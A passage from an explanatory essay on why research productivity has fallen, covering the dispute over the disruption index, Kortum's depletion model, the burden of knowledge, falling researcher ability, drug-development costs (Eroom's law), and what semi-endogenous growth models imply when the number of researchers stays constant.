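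The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests other possible causes. Large companies use political connections to hold off competitors, and market leaders are both better connected and less innovative. Federal regulation alone does not seem to explain the decline. Slower workforce growth since the 1970s was an important reason Americans started fewer firms.

Tadepalli's account is in some tension with the patent study it relies on. If markets had stopped rewarding inventive firms, the link between a firm's patents and its growth should have weakened, but Fort and colleagues found that it did not. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because part of their analysis excludes growth in employment, and hiring is one of the main ways successful firms gain market share. Still, a decline in what firms learn from one another fits their results better than a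 failure to reward inventors, because less learning would slow all firms at once.

The larger difficulty is that misallocation between firms would have had to cancel too much growth. If research productivity had stayed at its 1930s level, a 23-fold increase in research effort would by now have produced TFP growth of tens of percent a year. Misallocation would have had to cancel nearly all of that, and a larger share every decade. Research spending has roughly tripled since 1977, so misallocation since then would have had to cancel about two-thirds of the growth, which is less implausible but still a lot. Weak competition also explains little about chips, where progress is measured by the number of transistors on a chip and makers kept to their schedule for four decades. Weaker competition is a plausible cause of slow growth since the early 2000s, but it cannot be the main reason research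 effort had to grow so much before then.

### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Patents mostly cover things that firms hope to sell. For science itself, the argument has centred on the disruption index, which scores a paper by the way later papers cite it. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, the reasoning goes, later authors will cite it without citing the work it was built on. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula:

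disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper and none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Suppose six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If two cited only the paper and six cited both, the index would be −0.4, and the paper would count as "consolidating", meaning that it builds on earlier work without replacing it.

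In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on how disruptive they were. The average scores had dropped sharply since the 1950s. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* recounts that the result came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches. But the number of highly disruptive papers had held steady, according to Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023). Their share fell because scientists were publishing far more papers that weren't highly disruptive.

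Holst and colleagues found that a bug in the software used for one of the study's charts hid about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with the maximum score of 1. Most of these works seemed to have no references. If a work lists no references, later works cannot cite them, so B and R are zero and a single citation gives it the maximum score. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the databases had failed to record. The share of these faulty records fell over time, so older work looked more disruptive than it was. Without the maximum scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

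Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics had checked papers from a worse database. The database behind the main result contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics checked, and had the correct references for 45 of those. When Park, Leahey and Funk left out every paper without references, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Using their critics' own statistical model, they found that the disruptiveness index fell by 0.082. They compare this with the gap of 0.091 between an average paper (0.040) and an average Nobel-winning paper (0.131).

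That comparison makes the decline look large, but it also gives a reason to distrust the index, because Nobel-winning papers average only 0.131 on a scale that runs up to 1. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 on the basis of just three later papers, if two cite it alone and one cites it along with its references. They also used another team's data to rank countries by the share of papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5 percent and Nigeria second with 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent. Few people would conclude that Iraq produces the most innovative science, and scientists in small, poorly funded research systems may cite differently for many reasons.

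Both sides published in *Nature* in August 2026. The critics had softened their title to say that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. But Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of them work, maintains in a statement that almost all of the decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, Park's business school, countered that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample, including obituaries and children's books, were not research.

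Another problem, which better records would not fix, is that R grows as scientists publish more papers and cite more in each. In the example above, if R rose from 2 to 12, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 even if nobody treated the paper differently. Alexander Petersen and colleagues call this citation inflation. The Economist reports that when they allowed for it, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also separates the growth of R from changes in how later papers treat a given work. Park and colleagues respond that when they drop R from the formula, the index still falls in the real citation record but stays flat when they shuffle the citations at random.

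Evidence that does not use citations would be more convincing. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some analyse the wording of patents, and one of these found that the average patent's disruptive potential had fallen to a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others cover car models, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. The exceptions to the decline are mostly in young or fast-changing areas, such as AI research after 2014. However, all three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on this one, and the team found the studies mainly by looking for work that cited the 2023 paper or three related ones, so the sample favours that paper's finding. Many of the studies also use the same index and so share its faults.

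The laws of physics can hardly explain a decline in woodblock prints. Perhaps any tradition becomes less disruptive as it matures, because there is more to build on. Weak competition explains the inventory's findings on how often new firms displace old ones at least as well as a shortage of ideas does.

The size of a field may also matter. Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021 that when a field publishes very many papers a year, citations concentrate on already famous papers and it is harder for new ideas to get noticed. If so, hiring more scientists would help less than it seems, even if discoveries were as easy to make as ever.

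The average disruption score has probably fallen, though by less than the 2023 paper reported, but it is a poor measure of how much scientists discover. The steady number of highly disruptive papers is more interesting because, if it reflects the number of major advances, science has produced them at a roughly constant rate while the number of scientists multiplied. That would resemble Philippon's constant gains, and each advance would still take more scientists than before.

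### Spreading research over more products

Research productivity could also have stayed constant on each product while researchers spread out over a growing number of products. Bloom and colleagues found declines even for single products such as chips, which is evidence against this explanation. Most chip research would still be shared if chips for phones, cars and data centres were counted as separate products, because a way to make smaller transistors helps with nearly all of them.

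The choice of products is more open to criticism. Chips, corn and wheat were all established by 1970. Research may well yield less as a field ages while new fields keep opening, and a study of old products would miss the new ones. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s. By then, firms in information industries, including software and telecommunications, had 37 percent. They suggest that a new field can produce a temporary burst of ideas.

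But new fields can reconcile steady growth with constant research productivity on each product only if the number of products grew at very nearly the same rate as American research effort, 4.3 percent a year. If the number of products had grown by 3 percent a year, researchers per product would have more than doubled in seventy years, and growth should have more than doubled too. No one has given a convincing reason why the two rates should match.

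### What people could repair

Governments can act if markets are wasting good ideas. Jerry Coughter, writing for the American innovation-policy organisation SSTI, notes that policy may have few options if researchers are producing too few ideas. But if firms have ideas and cannot expand, governments can help them find early customers and skilled technicians. A civilisation that relied on human scientists might take a century to fix its competition policy, but that delay would be short compared with the futures at stake.

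Moving people to better firms, or helping other firms catch up, raises productivity only until everyone uses the best methods known. After that, growth needs new ideas again. In the example of the two firms, average output can never exceed 120 units per worker, even if the better firm takes over the whole industry. Some of the causes may also be hard to repair. If Americans start fewer firms because the workforce is growing more slowly, a shrinking population would make the problem worse.

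If each researcher adds a constant amount of progress, a stable number of scientists could keep raising living standards forever, but at a falling percentage rate. If research productivity per product is constant, even a shrinking population could sustain exponential growth by working on fewer products. This is the most hopeful reading, but it has the least evidence. If each advance is inherently harder than the last, no reform will change that, and people can only do more research or find better ways of doing it.

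Research productivity has fallen 41-fold, and reforms that restored American growth to its earlier rate would raise productivity by less than a factor of two. Duplicated work and the choice of unit may explain a good part of the remaining fall, but a large part probably occurred because discoveries really do take more work now.

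## Why each discovery may cost more than the last

Economists have proposed several reasons why discoveries take more work than they used to. Earlier researchers may have already made the easy ones, and newcomers may have more to learn before they can contribute. As research expanded, institutions may have hired less able people or put more people to work on the same problems. Regulators and funders may also have made research more expensive. The long-run outlook depends on which explanation is right, because governments can loosen rules but can't replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

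### Running out of easy finds

The standard model of depletion comes from *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997). Over four decades, American research employment had grown sixfold while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant, and Kortum wanted a model that produced all three trends. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), sets out the steps.

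In a simple model, each researcher has ideas at a steady rate. Each idea is a way to make some product, and its quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution. An idea is worth patenting only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The first idea always does, the second has a 1 in 2 chance, and the nth has a 1 in n chance, because each of the n ideas is equally likely to be the best. After 1,000 ideas, a product has had about 7.5 improvements on average, and after a million, about 14.

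These numbers hold for any distribution, but the size of each improvement depends on how common excellent ideas are. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, one idea in 8 has a quality above 2, one in 64 has a quality above 4, and one in 512 has a quality above 8, so doubling the quality of the best find takes 8 times as many draws. The average percentage improvement is the same at every quality level, so a constant flow of patents produces exponential growth. Kortum proved that only the Pareto distribution has this property. Even then, the total number of ideas ever drawn has to grow exponentially, which requires more and more researchers.

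If excellent ideas are rarer than that, search becomes impractical much sooner. In an exponential distribution, where the chance of beating quality q is e^(−q), raising the best quality found from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many draws, and raising it from 20 to 40 takes almost 500 million times as many. If quality has an upper limit, as the efficiency of an engine does, no amount of searching will find an idea that exceeds it.

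The Pareto exponent corresponds to the difficulty parameter, β. With an exponent of 3, each doubling of technology divides research productivity by 8, which is close to the estimate for the American economy. Chips fit the model badly. Their β of 0.2 would require a distribution with so many brilliant ideas that the average quality is infinite, which Kortum's model rules out. Each generation of chips gave engineers better computers for designing the next, so they probably did not keep drawing from the same pool of ideas. Kortum left such effects out for simplicity, but suggested that discoveries might create general knowledge that improves the whole distribution.

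Newer patent data also fit the model less well. The model implies that patents per researcher fall as research accumulates. In support, Kortum could cite the number of patents granted to domestic inventors in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which showed no trend between 1952 and 1990. But Fort and colleagues found that American patents per research dollar have risen since 1977. Either patents now protect smaller advances or the pool of ideas has improved. The exponent is also uncertain. Kortum notes that the usual statistical estimates of how research affects productivity imply an exponent above 10, in which case doubling the best find would take over 1,000 times as many draws. Industrial research would then explain only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

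No policy can refill a fixed pool of discoveries, but this kind of depletion need not end progress. With an exponent of 3 and a constant number of researchers, the best find keeps improving and doubles each time cumulative research grows eightfold. In Kortum's model, progress does stop if the population and its skills stop growing, because improvements become harder to find while the market for them stays the same size, and eventually nobody can make a living from research. A government could still fund that research.

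### The burden of knowledge

Discovery could become harder even if good ideas were as plentiful as ever, because people have to learn what others already know before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, makes this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones 2005). Each generation inherits the last one's machines but has to learn its knowledge from scratch. As knowledge accumulates, inventors can study for longer, which leaves less time to invent, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. For instance, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip. He was perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

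Jones tested the theory on American patents from 1975 to 1999, using public records to find the ages of about 56,000 inventors. The age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.70 to 2.25, and teams in the United States grew by 17 percent per decade. Lone inventors became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best work rose by six years. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones 2008) found that they had become much less productive when young and did not make up for it later.

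Longer education and larger teams could have other causes, such as cheaper communication or a fashion for doctorates. But the theory also predicts, less obviously, that if inventing has to pay about equally well in every field, people in fields with more to learn should specialise more instead of studying longer. Inventors did get their first patent at an average age of about 29 in 30 of 36 technical fields, from furniture to nuclear technology, while average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Teams were also larger when a patent built on a longer chain of earlier patents. The age figures are less reliable, because the inventors whose birth dates Jones could find were not a random sample and the trend disappears among people who first patented after 35.

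These trends are too slow to explain most of the fall in research productivity. If inventors start 0.6 years later each decade, then after seven decades they start about four years later, which shortens a forty-year career by a tenth. Teams growing by 17 percent per decade would triple in size over the same period. Even if the larger teams made no better inventions than the small ones, output per inventor would fall about threefold, whereas American research productivity fell 41-fold.

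In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge can also fall if new ideas replace or simplify old ones, as when astronomers could learn Kepler's ellipses instead of Ptolemy's circles upon circles. Eric Gilliam, who writes the newsletter FreakTakes, used to believe in the burden of knowledge but now thinks the historical case for it is flimsy. The patent data are stronger evidence than that suggests, but they cover only 25 years, so they cannot show whether the burden has grown steadily for centuries or has sometimes fallen.

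### Less able researchers

If the people best suited to research enter it first, a fast-growing research workforce has to recruit people who are less good at it. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, as researchers rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent of the labour force. The number of researchers grew sixfold in that time, so on this estimate effective research only tripled.

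Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Researchers' pay also became more unequal, as expected if less able people had joined. Most of the estimated decline in average ability comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who do research fell, which slightly raised average ability.

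Dividing research spending by wages does not correct for this, because average pay falls along with average ability. A later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, concludes that the decline in research productivity is half as large after accounting for ability. Applied to the 2024 figures, this adjustment would lower β from 1.8 to about 1, the value at which each researcher adds a constant number of points to productivity.

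Other evidence is consistent with the pay data. In the appendix to the 2026 version, Ekerdt and Wu compare test scores from two surveys of young Americans, which began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores did not shift in the same way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s gathered about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. When Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes after 2002, the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the difference in inventors' citations. Larger teams do not seem to explain it, since adjusting for the number of co-inventors barely changes the result.

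This cause of falling research productivity should fade by itself, because average ability stops falling once the share of workers in research stops rising. But it would probably fall again in a country with a shrinking population that tried to maintain its research by employing a larger share of its workers as researchers. There would be little point in raising the average by dismissing the weaker half of researchers, because that would reduce total output unless they were getting in the way of the others.

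### Working on the same problems

Duplication depends on the number of researchers rather than their share of the workforce, so it does not fade in this way. Suppose there are 100 problems that could be solved this year, and each researcher picks one at random and solves it. With 100 researchers, about 63 problems get solved, because many researchers pick the same problem as someone else. With 200 researchers, about 87 get solved, so doubling the number of researchers increases the number of solved problems by only 37 percent.

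Real researchers do not choose their topics at random. They have reasons to avoid crowded topics (Benjamin Jones's model assumes that each inventor earns less when more inventors work in the same area), but they also crowd into fashionable ones. Some duplication is useful, because a second laboratory may catch the first one's mistake. Scientists could reduce wasteful duplication by sharing plans and failed experiments, though companies have little reason to tell competitors what does not work. Ekerdt and Wu's method cannot measure duplication, because duplication would lower output without making researchers' pay more unequal.

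### Drug development

Drug research is the best-known case in which discovery became more expensive while the tools improved. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. In a 2012 paper, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards). In an essay for the OECD, Scannell estimates the total fall at roughly a hundredfold. Meanwhile, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, the cost of reading a human genome fell from $3 billion to about $1,000.

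Adjusting for prices rather than wages makes the decline look steeper. At the price-adjusted rate, a halving every nine years, productivity would have fallen 17-fold between 1970 and 2007. Bloom and colleagues, who adjusted for wages, found an 11-fold fall, which is still very large for an industry whose instruments were improving so fast.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap, which the paper called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators had also become more cautious, companies tended to respond to difficulties by spending more, and laboratories had come to rely on screening huge numbers of chemicals against a single molecule. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* also cites regulators' lower tolerance of risk as a cause, along with the growing amount of evidence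 a company needs before regulators approve a drug and insurers pay for it.

The Beatles problem resembles Kortum's rule that only the best idea so far counts. But Scannell and a co-author argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that good existing drugs make undiscovered ones less valuable, not harder to discover. They are sceptical of "low-hanging fruit" explanations in general. People who offer these explanations rarely say which discoveries were easy, and may underestimate how hard the old ones were. The explanations are also circular if the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is that research has become less productive. Kortum's model avoids this circularity by making a separate prediction about patents, although recent data do not support that prediction well.

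Their own explanation is that drug companies test candidates in ways that poorly predict what happens in patients. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 chemicals, and the correlation between a chemical's test score and its benefit to patients is 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, screening 10,000 chemicals instead would make the top scorer about a fifth more beneficial on average. Raising the correlation to 0.6 would give the same improvement with the original 1,000. Faster screening could therefore fail to help if the tests became even slightly less reliable. Tests may have become less reliable because an animal test that works well for one disease soon leads to good drugs for it, and companies then turn to diseases for which no good test exists. Better tests could save a lot of money, since only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials win approval, and failures account for about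 75 percent of development costs, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling for pharmaceutical development*.

Costs have probably risen more slowly since 2010. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, the average cost of developing a drug rose by 43 percent between 2009 and 2018, less than the doubling Eroom's law predicts. The average cost itself is very uncertain. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery* cites $1.34 billion from the public accounts of mostly small and mid-sized companies, and about $2.8 billion from the confidential records of ten large ones. *Cancer medicines* credits drugs aimed at particular molecules with dramatically reversing the trend from the 1990s onward. These drugs may have rescued the industry's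 profits, but approvals per dollar kept falling until about 2010. Cancer and immune-system drugs also have a median cost of $2.8 billion, compared with less than $0.8 billion for neurology drugs.

Governments could relax drug regulation, though this would make drugs somewhat less safe. It is unclear how much that would help, because nobody has separated the effect of regulation from that of unreliable tests. Regulation cannot be the general explanation for falling research productivity, because chip makers need no regulator's approval for a smaller transistor and their research productivity fell too. Poor funding decisions could affect more fields. Myers and Tham (2025) note that some American academic scientists lack resources for reasons that seem unrelated to their productivity. Economists have struggled to estimate how much knowledge is lost as a result.

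### Forces that make discovery easier

Old ideas also help produce new ones. "Recombinant Growth" (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, models new ideas as combinations of existing ones. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. The number of combinations grows so fast that researchers could never try them all, and in the model the work of turning combinations into something useful eventually limits growth. Recombination is therefore a good reason to doubt that ideas will run out, but researchers are still needed to develop them. Most pairs are also worthless, and specialists may not notice a promising pair if the ideas come from different fields.

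Research productivity figures already include the help researchers get from better instruments. Without better computers, each doubling of chip density would presumably have taken more effort than it did.

New fields might offset declines in old ones by supplying easy discoveries. Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product, and all growth comes from opening new areas such as steam power, electricity, semiconductors and gene editing. If new areas had opened fast enough, research productivity across the economy would have stayed constant even as it fell in every field. Economy-wide research productivity fell steeply, so new areas did not make up for the decline, though a richer area could still appear.

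In *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find but thinks people also get better at finding them, because they do more research and do it more efficiently. Growth has sped up over the long run, so people must usually have improved faster than the difficulty rose. If only difficulty mattered, hunter-gatherers would have progressed fastest, because they had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. Crawford regards the slowdown of the past fifty years as an aberration and sees no reason for the long-term pattern to change. In *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, Holden Karnofsky instead expects further stagnation by default, and lists population growth among the most likely ways to avoid it.

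Crawford is right that difficulty alone cannot explain the pace of progress, but "getting better at finding ideas" covers both more productive researchers and more researchers. The world's population has grown from a few million before farming to over 8 billion, and a much larger share of people now do research. Progress could have accelerated for that reason alone, even if each researcher achieved less over time. In the past century, where economists can separate the two, output per unit of research effort fell in nearly every case despite computers and the internet. The historical record is therefore weak grounds for optimism about a world in which the number of researchers stops growing. Such a world would need something that improved research much more than computers have. Writing, printing and the experimental method may have improved it that much, but they came too rarely to form a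 trend.

### How much each cause might explain

Research productivity in the United States fell 41-fold over seven decades. Lower average ability might account for a factor of 2 in that fall, larger teams for a factor of 3 at most, and duplication for a factor of about 2 if λ is 3/4. Multiplied together, these make 12, leaving a factor of a little over 3 for depletion, regulation and everything else. This calculation is rough, because the estimates cover different periods and partly overlap, but it suggests that easy discoveries could be running out much more slowly than the raw figures imply. The burden of knowledge would still make progress harder as knowledge grows, however many ideas remain undiscovered.

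| Proposed cause | Evidence | Could people reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depletion of easy finds | Kortum's model fits flat patenting up to 1990, but not chips or the later rise in patents per research dollar | No, but new fields or general knowledge could offset it |
| Burden of knowledge | Later first patents, larger teams and narrower specialists in most technical fields | Partly, with better teaching and simpler theories |
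| Less able recruits | Pay, test scores and patent citations suggest that average ability has halved since 1960 | It should stop when the share of workers in research stops rising |
| Duplication | Plausible, but poorly measured | Partly, if researchers share plans and failures |
| Regulation and caution | Strongest for drugs; cannot explain chips | Yes, at some cost in safety |
| Unreliable tests for drugs | Small losses of accuracy can cancel large gains in speed | Yes, if researchers find better tests |
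| Poor funding decisions | Some productive researchers lack resources; the total loss is unknown | Yes |

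## How growth models tie progress to the number of researchers

Economists use two main families of models to work out what falling research productivity means for long-run growth. Fully endogenous growth models set the difficulty parameter, β, to zero, so a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. Semi-endogenous growth models set β above zero, so exponential growth lasts only as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. The evidence favours semi-endogenous models, which imply that a constant number of researchers would make progress ever more slowly, though without reaching a limit.

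### The fully endogenous model

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, set out the best-known model of the first kind. In simplified form, its equation for research is:

growth rate of A = δ × H

Here A is the stock of ideas, which Romer counts as designs for new goods. H is human capital in research, meaning the number of researchers weighted by their education and training, and δ is a constant. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption of constant research productivity.

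Romer reasoned that knowledge helps produce more knowledge. An engineer today may have studied for as long as one a century ago, but gets more done by using what engineers have worked out since. For growth to stay constant, the number of new designs each researcher produces has to be exactly proportional to the stock of existing designs, so that doubling the stock doubles each researcher's output. Romer admitted that this makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result". He chose exact proportionality because it simplified the mathematics and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

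Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992) reached a similar result with a model in which each innovation raises productivity by the same percentage. Having more researchers brings the next innovation sooner, and later innovations are no harder to find than earlier ones.

In both models, growth speeds up whenever the number of researchers rises. American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, so the growth rate should have doubled about every 16 years. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones pointed out that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model.

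Young, in *Growth without Scale Effects*, and several other economists tried to preserve the assumption of constant research productivity by modeling researchers as spread over a growing number of products. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that this works only if the number of products grows at exactly the same rate as the population. Growth accelerates if the number of products grows more slowly than that, and if it grows faster, improvements to existing products taper off and long-run growth again depends on population growth.

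### The semi-endogenous model

Jones's 1995 model, and later ones by Kortum and by Paul Segerstrom (1998), let ideas get harder to find. Their common core is the formula that Bloom and colleagues used, with the duplication parameter added:

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, here the number of researchers, and α is again a constant. A lower λ means more duplicated work, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. When β is zero and λ is one, the equation reduces to Romer's.

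If the stock of ideas grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the formula must stay constant too. When research effort grows by 1 percent, R^λ grows by about λ percent. When the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, A^(−β) shrinks by about β percent. These changes cancel out if:

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R

With λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort therefore has to grow by 3 percent a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 1 percent a year. If the stock grows faster than 1 percent, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than research effort and the stock's growth slows, while if it grows more slowly, its growth picks up.

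Income per person is proportional to A^σ, where σ (sigma) measures how strongly income responds to ideas. The share of people who work in research cannot rise forever, so in the long run research effort grows only as fast as the population, at a rate of n. This gives:

long-run growth of income per person = σ × (λ/β) × n = γ × n

The parameter γ (gamma), which equals λσ/β, measures how much a larger number of researchers eventually raises everyone's income. If σ and λ are 1 and β is 3, γ is a third, so population growth of 1 percent a year raises incomes by a third of a percent a year.

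In this model, a government cannot permanently raise growth by moving more people into research. If the share of workers in research doubles permanently, growth speeds up only for a while. Ignoring the small loss from having fewer people in other jobs, incomes end up 2^γ times as high as they would otherwise have been, which is 26 percent higher if γ is one third. In Romer's model, the same change would permanently double the growth rate.

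The temporary effect can last a long time. Jones calculates that growth would take 14 years to fall halfway from 2 percent to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2, as it is for computer chips. But with a β of 3, a long-run rate of 1 percent requires research effort to keep growing by 3 percent a year. If effort grew by only 1 percent a year, the long-run rate would be a third of a percent, and growth would take about 29 years to fall halfway from 1 percent to that rate.

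Better-trained researchers could in principle substitute for additional ones, but only if their abilities kept growing exponentially. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive. Twenty years of education then more than doubles productivity, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive than the last. The economist Robert Lucas avoided this limit in 1988 by assuming that people learn faster in proportion to what they already know. Jones objects that a child whose parents know twice as much would then have to learn twice as much per hour at school, and there is essentially no evidence of that.

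Semi-endogenous models also require exponential growth, in their case of the population. Jones defends this on the grounds that living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. That explains why a population can grow by a constant percentage, but growth may slow if people choose to have fewer children.

### If the number of researchers stays constant

If population stops growing, the formula for long-run growth gives a rate of zero, but progress continues because the growth rate approaches zero without reaching it. An effort-year, the amount of research the world does in one year at today's level, is a convenient unit for calculating how far progress gets.

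The growth rate of A^β is β times the growth rate of A. With λ at 1, that is β × α × R × A^(−β). Multiplying this by A^β gives the yearly increase in A^β, which is β × α × R. The stock of ideas has dropped out, so every effort-year adds the same amount to A^β, however advanced technology already is. If today's stock is A0 and it grows at a rate of g0, then after E effort-years:

A / A0 = (1 + β × g0 × E)^(1/β)

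For example, suppose β is 3 and the stock of ideas, A, now grows by 1 percent a year. If research effort stays constant, A³ rises each year by 3 percent of today's value. Doubling A requires A³ to reach 8 times today's value, an increase of 700 percent, which takes 233 years. Doubling A again requires A³ to reach 64 times today's value, which takes about 1,870 more years. A third doubling would take almost 15,000 more. The growth rate of A falls to 0.25 percent after a century and to 0.03 percent after a thousand years.

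The table shows the results for other values of β, again starting from growth of 1 percent a year.

| β | Years until the first doubling | Further years until the second | Stock of ideas after 1,000 years (today = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69 | 69 | about 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 74 | 85 | 243 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 11 |
| 2 | 150 | 600 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 233 | 1,867 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 620 | 19,840 | 2.2 |

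If β is 1, researchers add a constant amount each year, as in Philippon's model. Ekerdt and Wu's estimates also imply a β of about 1 after adjusting for the falling average ability of researchers. With β at 1, the second doubling would take 200 years instead of 1,867, so the long-run outlook depends heavily on the disputed cause of the decline in research productivity.

These figures also extrapolate far beyond the evidence. American TFP has only about tripled since the 1930s, and a β of 3 summarises that period. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) points out that economists assume a constant β largely for convenience. Beyond some level of technology, discovery could become easier, come in waves with each major new technology, or end because no useful ideas remain.

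With β at 3 and growth at 1 percent a year, the formula implies that all research to date amounts to about 33 effort-years, or 33 years of research at today's level. This is plausible because it is fairly close to the total of about 23 that would result if research effort had always grown by 4.3 percent a year. A constant research workforce would match all previous research within a few decades. But it would need more than two centuries to double the stock of ideas, because that takes seven times as much research as people have done so far.

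If researchers duplicate each other's work, the outlook for a constant workforce is better. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a review by Sequeira and Neves, who found fairly strong diminishing returns to additional research, so λ may be well below 1. Only the ratio of β to λ can be estimated from a record of steady growth, and it is about 3 for the United States. If λ is a half, β is therefore about 1.5, and a constant number of researchers would double the stock of ideas in 122 years instead of 233. The difficulty of finding ideas would have risen more slowly than it seemed, because much of the extra effort was repetition. But expanding research would help less, since doubling the number of researchers would speed up discovery by only 41 percent.

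A slower rate of discovery does not necessarily make any particular life worse. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, argues that a larger population produces both ideas and people faster. If a fixed share of people do research and do not repeat each other's work, the ten-billionth person born from now will have about the same technology whether the population is large or small. In a smaller population, that person will be born later, which leaves more time for a disaster to strike first.

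The conclusion that progress never stops also depends on knowledge lasting forever. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) build a semi-endogenous model in which some ideas become obsolete each period. Sustained growth still requires a growing population. With a constant population, a stable version of this economy would settle at a fixed level of knowledge, where new ideas only replace the lost ones. Even small losses could matter. If β is 3, the stock of ideas now grows by 1 percent a year after losses, and 0.1 percent disappears each year, the stock would level off at about 2.2 times its present size. It is unclear how realistic this is, because productivity does not fall when a better idea replaces an old one, but knowledge that nobody learns any more is lost.

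Le Van and colleagues also find that if knowledge makes further discovery difficult enough, an economy may swing between high and low innovation. When the stock of ideas is above its trend, researchers find too few new ones to replace those that become obsolete. The stock then falls, which makes discovery easier again. They chose their numbers to show that such cycles are possible, without fitting them to a real economy.

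### Where American growth came from

If population growth of 1 percent a year supports income growth of only a third of a percent, it can't alone explain why American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since the 1950s. Jones divides that growth into five parts.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More education per worker | 0.5 | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
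| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 | Gains end once everything is in its best use |
| A larger population | 0.3 | Continues for as long as the population grows |

Average education rose by almost a year per decade in the twentieth century, and each extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent. This source of growth is fading because the shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have levelled off since the 1990s. The share of Americans in work rose from about 55 percent in 1950 to about 62 percent. Research can still expand, but it too has already grown a lot. American investment in research, software and entertainment rose from around 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent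 in recent years (Jones 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*).

Once the first four sources run out, only the last remains, which leaves growth of about 0.3 percent a year. They could take a long time to run out, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for decades as more people in countries such as China and India enter research. The 0.3 percent figure assumes that the population keeps growing by 1 percent a year, and it would be lower if the population grew more slowly.

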